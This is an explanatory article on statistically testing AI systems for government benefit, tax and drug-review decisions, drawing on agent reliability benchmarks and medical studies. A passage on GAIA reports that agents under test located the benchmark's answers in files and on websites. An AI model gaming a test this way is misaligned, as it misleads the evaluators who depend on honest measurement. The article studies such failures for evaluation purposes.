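(x × cost of a wrongful refusal) + (y × cost of a wrongful approval) ≤ S

Suppose that refusing an eligible family does $10,000 of harm, and that paying an ineligible one costs $1,000 because the agency can recover some of the money. Suppose also that replacing the reviewed process with a machine saves $50,000 on review for every 1,000 cases but adds six mistakes. The agency should keep its reviewers if all six are wrongful refusals, which cost $60,000, but not if all six are wrongful approvals, which cost only $6,000.

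These costs also determine how confident a machine should be before it approves a claim. Approval is cheaper on average when the probability that the claimant is eligible exceeds

cost of a wrongful approval ÷ (cost of a wrongful approval + cost of a wrongful refusal)

which is 9% in this example. A drug regulator that considered a wrongful approval nine times as harmful as a wrongful refusal would want 90%. Both thresholds assume good calibration, so that about 9% of the claims to which the model gives a 9% chance really are eligible. Costs can't settle the matter alone, though. Officials generally have to find that a claimant qualifies, and a 9% chance falls well short of that.

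### Tests without a single error

If a model gets a share p of cases wrong, the probability that it gets n randomly chosen cases all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agency that wants 95% confidence in an error rate below p needs enough cases to bring that probability down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

This gives 299 error-free cases for an error rate below 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. The upper limit on the error rate after n error-free cases is about 3 ÷ n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

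Even a few errors raise the limit considerably:

| Errors observed | Observed rate in 3,000 cases | 95% upper limit in 3,000 cases | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% | 2,995 |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% | about 4,740 |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% | about 7,750 |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.57% | about 16,960 |

A good model will often fail a test that allows no errors. One with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the permitted maximum, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 cases without a mistake. Its developers will then want to fix the fault and continue the count. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this is unsafe even for ordinary software, because a fix can introduce a new fault and only a long run without failure afterwards can show that it hasn't. Retraining a model may also change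 its answers to many other cases, so the count should restart from zero with fresh cases.

Only cases in which the error could occur count towards n. To show that a fraud model misses fewer than 1% of frauds (a sensitivity above 99%), an agency needs 299 known frauds, and the model must flag them all. To find that many, investigators must examine about 15,000 randomly chosen claims if 2% of claims are fraudulent, or about 150,000 if 0.2% are. Testing specificity requires examining far fewer claims because most claims are honest.

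### Comparing the machine with people

An agency can skip the comparison with people if the machine's error rate is below S ÷ C, because the machine would then be good enough even if reviewed decisions were always right. Showing that the rate is below the limit of 0.05% takes 5,990 cases without an error. A machine that errs in 1% of cases would get about 60 of them wrong, so the agency would have to show that reviewed decisions are hardly more accurate than the machine's.

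That is a test of non-inferiority, with S ÷ C as the margin. Suppose that the machine and the reviewers decide separate random groups of cases, and that both truly err at the same rate p. For a margin d, each group needs about

n = 6.18 × 2p(1 − p) ÷ d²

cases. The factor 6.18 gives a machine that is truly as good an 80% chance of passing, and one that is worse by the full margin only a 5% chance. With p at 1% and d at 0.05 points, n is about 490,000 in each group.

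The formula divides by the square of the margin, so a tenfold increase in the cost of an error multiplies the number of cases needed by a hundred. The next table applies the formula to invented costs, again with true error rates of 1%.

| Decision | Saving per case | Cost of an error | Margin (percentage points) | Cases in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small benefit payment | $50 | $5,000 | 1 | about 1,200 |
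| Choice of inspection target | $100 | $20,000 | 0.5 | about 4,900 |
| Stopping a family's benefit | $50 | $100,000 | 0.05 | about 490,000 |
| Drug approval | $2 million | $2 billion | 0.1 | about 122,000 |

A large benefits agency could collect 490,000 cases, although finding the right answer to each would be very expensive. A drug regulator that makes 50 decisions a year would need more than 2,400 years for each group, so this kind of comparison cannot show that a machine approves drugs as well as people do. A model that scores biopsies is far easier to test, because a single trial produces hundreds or thousands of readings.

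Testing both on the same cases takes fewer of them. In separate groups, one side may happen to get harder cases, and the sample has to be large enough for such luck to even out. When the machine and the reviewers decide the same cases, that luck disappears, and any case that both get right or both get wrong adds nothing to the difference between them. Only cases that exactly one of them gets wrong matter:

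n = 6.18 × (share of cases that exactly one gets wrong) ÷ d²

If the machine and the reviewers it is meant to replace each err in 1% of cases, and half of their errors fall on the same cases, then only one of them is wrong in 1% of cases and the agency needs about 247,000 cases. If nine-tenths of their errors coincide, that share falls to 0.2% and the agency needs about 49,000. If their errors are unrelated, the number is still 490,000, but both can be tested on the same set of cases. The reviewers must not see the machine's answers, or some of the shared errors will come from copying.

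### Failures too rare to test for

The US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this target with the average success rates usually used in tests of AI. The target is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft contains many critical systems.

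By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate of one failure per billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years of non-stop flying by 1,000 aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A single unit that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 units running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

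Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion. In their analysis, an observer who knew nothing about a system beforehand and has seen it run for t hours without failing should give it only a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing. Anyone much more confident than that has to rely on something other than the test.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that remain are the ones that rarely cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation.

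Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority's answer. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are unrelated, at least two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But we can't assume the failures are unrelated. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than unrelated failures would produce. Some inputs are harder than others, and programmers who work separately tend to make mistakes on the same ones.

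Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that act rarely but that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 16 days instead of 1.14 million years. Many regulatory models are like this. A benefits agency, for example, could run a million old claims through one overnight. But someone would have to determine the right answer to every claim, which at $50 each would cost $50 million. In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, a follow-up to their own earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the answer key and the test equipment now matter more.

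Engineers reply that a test is only one kind of evidence. They also trust a system because its design is simple, it differs little from one with a good record, or a mathematical proof shows that it meets its specification. Aviation regulators have long certified critical software largely on evidence of how developers built and checked it.

Littlewood and Strigini accept that such evidence helps but doubt that it makes up the whole shortfall. If a development method has succeeded in all n previous uses, and nothing else is known about it, the estimated chance of success next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which is far too low for a system that people's lives depend on. A proof can contain mistakes, and the formal description it covers may not match the real system and its surroundings. Combining all this evidence with a long test justifies more confidence than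 any one part, though in their judgement not dramatically more.

Their 2011 article rejects a single numerical limit for all software, because a nuclear protection system may have only a few lines of code and air traffic control has vastly more. It also argues that good design practice is mainly evidence for a program's "probability of perfection", the chance that it contains no faults at all. This is little help with a machine learning model already known to get 1% of cases wrong, but it can help with the ordinary code around the model. An agency could prove, for example, that its software never lets the model refuse a claim, only approve it or pass it to a person. The proof would not show how accurate the model is.

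Most regulatory decisions don't need to be as reliable as aviation. An agency that can tolerate one wrong payment in 1,000 can test whether its software meets that rate. The argument about rare failures applies to disasters, such as a fault that stops every pension in the country on the same day. Limiting the damage from such a fault is easier than proving that it will never occur. For instance, the agency can cap how many payments the software may stop in a day.

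### Errors in the answer key

All these calculations assume that the tester knows the right answers. τ-bench, a widely used test of AI agents, simulates customer service and includes 50 airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues report that an earlier check by Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of them, including ambiguous instructions and wrong answers in the key. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26, on which the agents' measured accuracy was significantly higher. Measured calibration also improved, because a faulty answer key no longer made agents look overconfident when they were confident and right.

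Even a small share of wrong answers in the reference standard can hide a very good model. Suppose that each case has a yes-or-no answer, that the model errs at rate e and the reference standard at rate r, and that their errors are unrelated. They will disagree at the rate

e + r − 2er

If a model errs in 0.1% of cases and the reference standard errs in 2%, the model's measured error rate will be about 2.1%, or 21 times its true rate. Testing more cases would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

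The agency can deal with this by sending the disagreements to a senior panel. In a test of 10,000 cases, the panel would have about 210 to settle, and on average it would miss fewer than one case because the model and the reference standard had made the same mistake. This works only if their errors are unrelated. A model trained on officials' past decisions may have learned their mistakes, and if it errs in 2% of cases but always where the officials do, the test will find none of its errors. The panel should therefore also examine a random sample of the cases where the model and the reference standard agreed.

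Using a second AI model to grade the first is cheap but has a similar weakness. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had LLMs grade one another on multiple-choice questions with known answers. The graders overstated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have made the same mistake. They also understated the accuracy of stronger models, which got no credit for questions the grader had got wrong.

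### Small groups and shared mistakes

Small groups need tests of their own. Suppose 1% of claimants have a rare disability. A random test of 2,995 claims will include about 30 of theirs. If the model makes no errors, the agency can be 95% confident that the overall error rate is below 0.1%, but for this group the upper limit is 9.5%. To lower that limit to 1%, the agency has to find and test 299 such claims, again with no errors, and it needs another 299 for each further group it wants to check. Very small groups may not file that many claims in a year.

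The sample-size formulas also treat each test case as separate evidence. If 3,000 claims come from 30 offices, and the claims within each office are somewhat alike, the test contains less information than its size suggests. With k cases per office and a correlation of c between errors in the same office, the equivalent number of independent cases is roughly

n ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × c]

A correlation of 0.1 reduces the effective sample size from 3,000 claims to about 275. A test without errors would then support an upper limit on the error rate of about 1.1%, instead of the 0.1% that 3,000 independent claims would support.

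Similar errors also matter after the test, when many offices or agencies use one model. Officials make different mistakes, so a person whom one office wrongly refuses may succeed at another, but a shared model will tend to refuse that person everywhere. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces this concern to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can be the best choice for each organisation and still leave society worse off than if the organisations judged separately and less accurately. In drug approval, if several companies used the same model to score biopsies, one flaw could bias the evidence for all their products. However, a shared mistake is easier to correct everywhere once someone has found it.

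Buying models from different companies may help less than one would expect. Kim and colleagues examined 71 LLMs on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided. The researchers also simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each employer ranked applicants with a randomly chosen LLM, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had ranked them at random. Some of that gap is legitimate, since even perfect employers would agree that certain applicants are unsuitable. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 among the errors of models from OpenAI,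 Anthropic and Google on 568 questions.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question how much of this agreement is surprising. When they reanalysed the kind of data Kim and colleagues had used and allowed for the difficulty of each question, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But they also found that this adjustment can hide real similarity between models, because questions that all the models get wrong look difficult. They could not determine whether the excess agreement came from the difficulty of the questions or the similarity of the models.

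A second model added as a safeguard will miss many of the same cases under either explanation. The dispute matters more when an agency is deciding whether a person would do better. If the cases are inherently hard, people may struggle with them too, but if the models fail because they learned from the same data, a person has a better chance of spotting the mistake.

### How often do people err?

When two officials give different answers to a yes-or-no question about the same case, one of them must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half the rate at which they disagree. If they disagree on 10% of cases, they are wrong at least 5% of the time on average, and more if they are both wrong on some of the other cases. This holds only when there is one right answer, and the law sometimes lets officials choose between several.

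Agencies seldom have two officials decide the same cases separately, so most of the evidence on human error is indirect. In the United States, the Social Security Administration awards disability benefits to people whose health prevents them from working. In 2000, the share of applications approved ranged from 31% in Texas to 65% in New Hampshire, according to NBER's *Errors in the Social Security Disability Award Process*. Some of the gap may reflect differences in applicants' health or the local job market, but some very likely came from differences in how officials decided.

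In *How Large are the Classification Errors in the Social Security Disability Award Process?*, Benitez-Silva, Buchinsky and Rust compared the Social Security Administration's final decisions with applicants' own reports of their ability to work. They treated both as imperfect but unbiased signs of whether a person was disabled. They estimated that about 20% of people who received benefits were not disabled, and that 60% of rejected applicants were disabled. They also built a statistical rule from some of the health information that the agency already used, and its error rate was significantly lower than the agency's.

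These figures also depend on an imperfect reference standard. In *Disability Insurance*, Low and Pistaferri (2019) found that mistakes in people's reports of their own condition make the agency's errors look more common than they are. The published version (Low and Pistaferri, 2025) still concludes that wrongful rejections are widespread. Women who were unable to work were 12.8 percentage points more likely to be rejected than men in the same position, after allowing for health conditions, occupation and demographics.

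If people err this often, it takes far fewer cases to show that a machine is better. If officials are wrong in 20% of cases and a machine in 15%, about 700 cases in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, compared with 490,000 when both err in 1% of cases and the margin is 0.05 points. But nobody can say with much certainty which of those applicants are truly disabled.

An agency's own accuracy figures may be unreliable. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears appeals over veterans' benefits, reported that 94% of its decisions were accurate. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, by Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, covers nearly 600,000 of the Board's cases from 2003 to 2016, when staff attorneys checked a random 5–10% of draft decisions for legal errors. It concludes that the 94% figure was wrong, and co-author David Ames called the figure "an essentially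 arbitrary number" (Medical Xpress, 2019).

Even with a random sample, measured accuracy depends on what the checkers count as an error. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the Board's staff look for types of error that the Board itself has defined, and the Board also tracks what happens to its decisions in court. A decision can contain none of those errors and still wrongly deny a veteran benefits. An agency that used such a figure for h would overestimate its own staff's accuracy and might reject a machine that makes fewer mistakes than they do.

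## How reliable are current AI systems at regulatory work?

Developers usually report the share of test tasks an AI system completes correctly in one attempt. A regulator also needs to know whether the system would decide the same case the same way twice, whether rewording a letter would change its answer, and how serious its mistakes are.

### Why an average can mislead

Suppose an agent completes a task correctly 95% of the time, and each attempt is independent. The chance that it succeeds in all of eight attempts is 0.95⁸, or about 66%, while the chance that it succeeds at least once is almost 100%. Researchers call these measures pass^k and pass@k respectively, where k is the number of attempts. Pass@k suits a programmer, who can test several versions of a piece of code and keep one that works, but a benefits agency has no such way of telling which of eight answers is right.

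The same arithmetic applies to a single case with eight steps, if the agent has to get every step right. To finish 99% of such cases correctly, it would need to get each step right 99.87% of the time.

A second agent could also average 95% by always succeeding on 95% of cases and always failing on the rest. Either agent would make about 500 errors in 10,000 benefit claims. The second agent's errors might all involve people with irregular earnings, and once the agency noticed this it could send those claims to staff. The first agent's errors have no pattern, so one claimant could lose a benefit that a neighbour in identical circumstances gets. But random errors are easier to reduce. If the agency ran every claim three times and took the majority answer, the first agent's error rate would fall from 5% to about 0.7%, while the second agent's would stay at 5% because it would repeat the same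 mistakes.

In drug safety, inconsistency can hide a problem. Regulators and companies code reported side effects with MedDRA, a medical dictionary containing tens of thousands of terms, and look for terms that come up unusually often with one drug. If a model codes the same symptom under different terms on different days, it splits the reports among those terms, and none of the counts may look unusual.

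### Testing agents more than once

Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure these properties separately. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 questions from GAIA, a test for general AI assistants, that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. They also used the 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench whose answers had passed an earlier check. In these tasks, the AI agent looks up a customer's record, applies the airline's written policy, and changes a booking or pays a refund. This is fairly close to what a benefits caseworker does.

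The study's protocol calls for five runs of each task under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. They also changed the format of the data and made some of the agent's software tools fail. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another LLM, GPT-4o, checked the record of each run for broken rules.

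They group their twelve measures under four headings: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way each time. The most important part is outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds on a task in a share p of its runs, the task's score is

(2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, because the score measures only consistency, so it means little without the agent's accuracy rate. The study also compares actions and costs between runs. Agents tended to use the same types of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

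Robustness is whether the agent still works when conditions change. The score is its accuracy under the changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1.

Predictability is how well the agent's confidence predicts its success. One part is calibration, which is how closely the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. Another is discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the wrong answers.

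Safety has a narrow meaning in this study. It covers how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm that could do:

safety = 1 − (share of runs with a broken rule × average severity)

Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging could hide a rare disaster.

### What has improved

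Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the results. The table combines the tracker's τ-bench pages for Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 with its GAIA leaderboard.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **τ-bench** | | | |
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
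| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Runs without a broken rule | 36% | 95% | 94% |
| **GAIA** | | | |
| Accuracy | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Calibration | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Runs without a broken rule | 99% | 100% | 99% |

Calibration has improved a great deal, and newer models break far fewer of the airline's rules. Consistency has improved much less. Claude 3 Haiku gets a high consistency score on GAIA mainly because it fails most questions every time. GPT-5.5 answers many more questions correctly but often gets a different result when given the same question again. In testing, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of approaching a task.

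Discrimination has improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average accuracy of the 15 models, at 80%, but its average discrimination was only 0.54, so its confidence was almost useless for identifying its mistakes. Its predictability score on Princeton's page for Google's models is still at least 0.80 on both benchmarks, because good calibration also raises that score.

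GPT-5.5's airline results show the gap between its average success rate and the share of tasks it solved every time. The published scores are consistent with three runs of each of the 26 tasks, or 78 runs, although the protocol specifies five runs per task. If so, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 62 runs, an average of 79.5%. But its results varied between runs on five tasks, and it solved only 18 or 19 tasks (69% or 73%) every time.

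It also broke a rule in five of the 78 runs, or about 6%. The average severity of those violations was 0.6, and a medium violation scores 0.5, so at least one must have been serious. With so few runs, the true rate could be as high as 13%, or higher still because the runs repeat the same 26 tasks. For all the models, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which would especially worry a benefits agency.

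Most models scored close to 1 when their tools failed, but this is less impressive because the agents probably encountered few of the failures. The test made 20% of tool calls fail at first, but the outline of its code shows it automatically retrying each failed call up to three times. If the code follows that outline, only about 2% of calls would return a fault to the agent.

Rewording caused more trouble, particularly on GAIA, where it cut Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy by about a third and GPT-5.5's by 9%. Claimants write to an agency in their own words, sometimes in a second language or on a phone. If a model does worse with such messages, its errors will fall more heavily on people who already find official forms difficult.

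Averaged across the two benchmarks, overall reliability ranges from 0.69 for Claude 3 Haiku, the least accurate model, to 0.87 for the best model, while accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%. The researchers conclude that reliability has lagged behind capability. Part of the difference between the two ranges comes from how they built the reliability score. An agent that fails five tasks out of six can still get 0.69, because it gets credit for failing consistently and its robustness is measured only against its own poor baseline. The separate scores for consistency and discrimination are better evidence for the researchers' conclusion.

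Rabanser and colleagues also argue that rising accuracy does not guarantee reliability. An agent that is always right is consistent, but of two agents that are both 80% accurate, one may fail on the same identifiable tasks each time while the other fails unpredictably. An agency could work around the first agent's failures much more easily.

### How far the results apply

Neither set of tasks is large enough to establish the low error rates that a regulator might require. A model that solved all 26 airline tasks could still have an error rate as high as 11%, and one that answered all 165 GAIA questions correctly could have an error rate as high as 1.8%. The tasks are also general rather than specific to regulatory work. The researchers used only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each benchmark, and a different scaffold could change the results. They reduced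 the models' randomness where they could, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use. They tested no model released after May 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) argues that comparisons between agents can also change with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge. It keeps the four dimensions but adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world or retain memory. Both matter for an agent that can stop a payment, because the agency has to be able to reverse the agent's action and prevent it from doing the same to the next claimant.

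The researchers also had to correct their formula for outcome consistency. The original scored any task with mixed results as zero, even four successes out of five. *New Paper*, an AI as Normal Technology article about the preprint, gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency. The corrected averages for the 15 models run from 0.55 to 0.87.

They also found that agents could find GAIA's answers. One file that agents could open contained the answer, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and some agents went straight to websites that hosted the answers. The researchers closed these routes before producing the final results. An agency that tests an agent on old cases should likewise block access to the published decisions, which the agent may be able to find online.

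### Longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how their success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more for 50% success, but 3 hours 6 minutes for 80% success.

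A regulator might want 99% success or more, since at 80% an agency would get 2,000 of every 10,000 cases wrong. METR estimates horizons by fitting an S-shaped (logistic) curve to a model's results on tasks of different lengths. Extending a curve through those two points to 99% success gives a task of about four minutes. This is a very rough illustration, because the 16 hours is a lower limit and few tests cover that end of the curve. Still, it shows that saying the model can do two days' work is misleading without the success rate.

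METR's tasks mostly involve software, where a program can often check the result. A drug reviewer might spend 16 hours deciding whether missing data undermine a trial, and no program can check that judgement. METR's time horizons therefore can't be converted directly into hours of regulatory work.

### Tests closer to a regulator's work

Agencies rarely publish tests of AI on their own files, so the most useful evidence comes from similar work in medicine, tax and law. Most of that evidence is about models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do considerably better.

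Much of the work in product approval is reading and summarising studies. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original texts, looking for conclusions broader than the source supported. Even when prompted for accuracy, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases. The test is strict. It counts changing "the drug reduced relapses" to "the drug reduces relapses" as an overgeneralisation, because this turns a result about the people in one trial into a claim about patients in general, but the change may not mislead a reviewer. It becomes a serious error if the summary omits that the trial excluded people with kidney disease, because the regulator has to decide which patients the drug's label should cover.

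In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (2025), Wu and colleagues put 800 medical questions to seven LLMs and checked whether the cited sources supported the answers. When GPT-4o used web search, its sources didn't support about 30% of its individual statements. That figure is approximate because an LLM-based system did the checking, and it agreed with a consensus of doctors 88% of the time. An unsupported statement may still be true, but a reviewer couldn't rely on the citation as evidence for it.

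LLMs look much better at screening studies, which means going through thousands of papers to find those relevant to a question. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao et al., 2025) tested otto-SR, a system that used GPT-4.1 for this step. It had a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.9%, compared with 81.7% and 98.1% for the usual two human reviewers. If 100 of 10,000 papers were relevant, otto-SR would miss about 3 of them and the human reviewers about 18, while both would keep around 200 irrelevant papers.

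The system also extracted data from the papers with 93.1% accuracy, against 79.7% for people. These are the developers' own results. But an agency that rejected the system because it misses 3% of relevant papers would be relying instead on human reviewers, who miss far more. Using the extracted numbers unchecked would be harder to justify, since one wrong figure for deaths in a large trial could change the conclusion about a drug.

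To decide what someone is entitled to, a model has to apply precise rules to that person's circumstances. *TaxCalcBench* (2025), by Bock and colleagues, gave leading models of the time 51 simplified US federal tax cases and compared their answers with correctly calculated returns. The best model got fewer than a third of the returns right. A tax return is a demanding test because a single early mistake affects many later lines. Ordinary software has done these calculations reliably for decades, so an agency could have an LLM read a claimant's payslips and leave the calculation to a conventional program. The agency would then have the much narrower task of measuring how often the LLM misreads a payslip.

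Supervision and enforcement staff have to establish what the law requires before they accuse a firm of breaking it. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2025) put just over 200 queries to commercial legal research tools that retrieve documents from a legal database before answering. The researchers checked the answers by hand and counted one as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. The tools were 2024 products, and the researchers deliberately included difficult questions, so the rate in everyday use may well be lower.

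Rabanser and colleagues cite a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. They suggest that testing its calibration and asking it the same questions repeatedly could have exposed the problem before release. If a city fines a firm for following the city's own advice, the firm has good reason to feel badly treated, even if the advice was right for most other firms.

### Elsa's errors

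Most public evidence on the accuracy of the FDA's Elsa is anecdotal. Soon after Elsa launched in June 2025, FDA staff gave mixed accounts of it to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS, 2025). One reviewer had uploaded test reports, asked Elsa about them and compared them with international standards. The reviewer checked Elsa's answers and found them correct.

Later that month, FDA officials made a much stronger claim at an industry conference. According to RAPS, they said that Elsa cannot hallucinate if staff use it with document libraries, and that the agency was unlikely to connect it to the internet. RAPS later updated its story and headline to add context about the tool's design.

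In July, PharmExec's *Can AI Accelerate Clinical Review at FDA?* (2025) covered reports from anonymous FDA staff that Elsa was "confidently hallucinating" studies that did not exist. Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, acknowledged the problem.

These accounts don't necessarily conflict. A model that is given a test report can look up the answer in it, but a model that has to name studies from memory can easily invent them. The officials may have had this difference in mind. Even so, "cannot" is too strong, because a model can still misread a document, attach one trial's result to another, or leave out an important exception. The legal research tools made mistakes even though they had a database to draw on.

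The reassurance about the internet is also out of date, because the FDA now lists web search among the features of Elsa 4.0. Web search may help Elsa find real studies, but it can also bring in unreliable pages that were never part of an application. A new feature like this would normally call for a new test.

The FDA does not seem to have published any accuracy figure for Elsa 4.0. For a basic test, two experts could each check Elsa's answers to 299 randomly chosen reviewer questions against the documents. If they found no errors, the FDA could be 95% confident that the error rate for such questions was below 1%. At an hour per check, this would take only about 600 hours of expert time. The experts would have to read the original documents as well as the passages Elsa cites, because a summary that leaves out a side effect may contain no false statement for them to find.

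## Why can a model that passed its tests fail in use?

A test measures one version of a model on one collection of cases. Once an agency starts using the model, different cases arrive, people adapt to being judged by it, and the supplier may replace it with another version. Some failures begin earlier, with a test that gave the model a high score for the wrong thing.

### New places and new cases

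Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was built and tested on and those it meets in use. It can raise the error rate even if the model handles every type of case as well as before. Suppose a model errs in 1% of employees' benefit claims and 6% of self-employed people's. If self-employed people make 10% of the test claims, the overall error rate is 1.5%. If they later make 40% of claims, it is 3%. In general:

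overall error rate = the sum, over all groups, of (group's share of cases × error rate in that group)

An agency that knows the model's error rate for each group can predict this kind of failure from changes in its caseload. It can't predict failures this way when the correct decision for the same claim changes. If parliament raises the savings limit for a benefit, a model trained on old decisions will keep refusing people who now qualify, because their claims look just like those refused last year.

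The best measurements come from medicine, where many hospitals run the same model. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical records software, offers hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers usually score such models by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition gets a higher risk score than one who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version at three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three independent studies of more than 920,000 patients and found a pooled score of 0.65, with individual sites ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. At the alert threshold used in one of the studies, the model flagged only 33% of the patients who developed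 sepsis, and 12% of its flags were correct.

Distribution shift may not explain the whole gap. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the first version of the sepsis model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model was partly predicting something the doctor had noticed. Not all models get worse elsewhere, either. Epic's model for predicting general deterioration scored 0.79 in the independent studies that Patel and colleagues combined, compared with 0.80 in the company's own.

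The sepsis model has since improved. Wong and colleagues tested the second version on about 227,000 hospital visits in four US health systems and found an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's figures. The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 in the same study. But all four health systems had tuned the new version on data from their own past patients, so the study doesn't show how well it works without this tuning. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

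Even after tuning, a score meant different things in different health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system had to set its alert threshold at 14 and another at 37. If the first had used the second's threshold, it would have missed many more patients. A benefits agency that takes a model and its threshold from another region runs the same risk.

A model can also perform worse on more recent data. In *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs*, a model scored 0.76 on its original test images but 0.67 on a larger and more recent set. The patients in the newer set differed in vaccination status and in how ill they were, among other things, and the researchers could not be certain which change caused the drop.

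### Shortcuts

A model can score considerably higher on a test by using shortcuts, which are cues that lead to errors outside the test data. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a model trained on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. The model scored 0.931 on new images from those systems and 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana.

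Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the X-rays from one training hospital and only 1% of those from the other. A rule based only on which hospital an image came from would have scored 0.861 on the combined test. A network could identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time. When the researchers tested the pneumonia model on each hospital's images separately, where that cue was useless, its score fell to 0.805 and 0.733.

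They then built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as on its home test. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one hospital, the home score rose but the Indiana score didn't. This experiment is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the original drop, because a drop at a new site doesn't show which cue a model used, as *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) cautions. The Indiana results are imprecise, since only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia.

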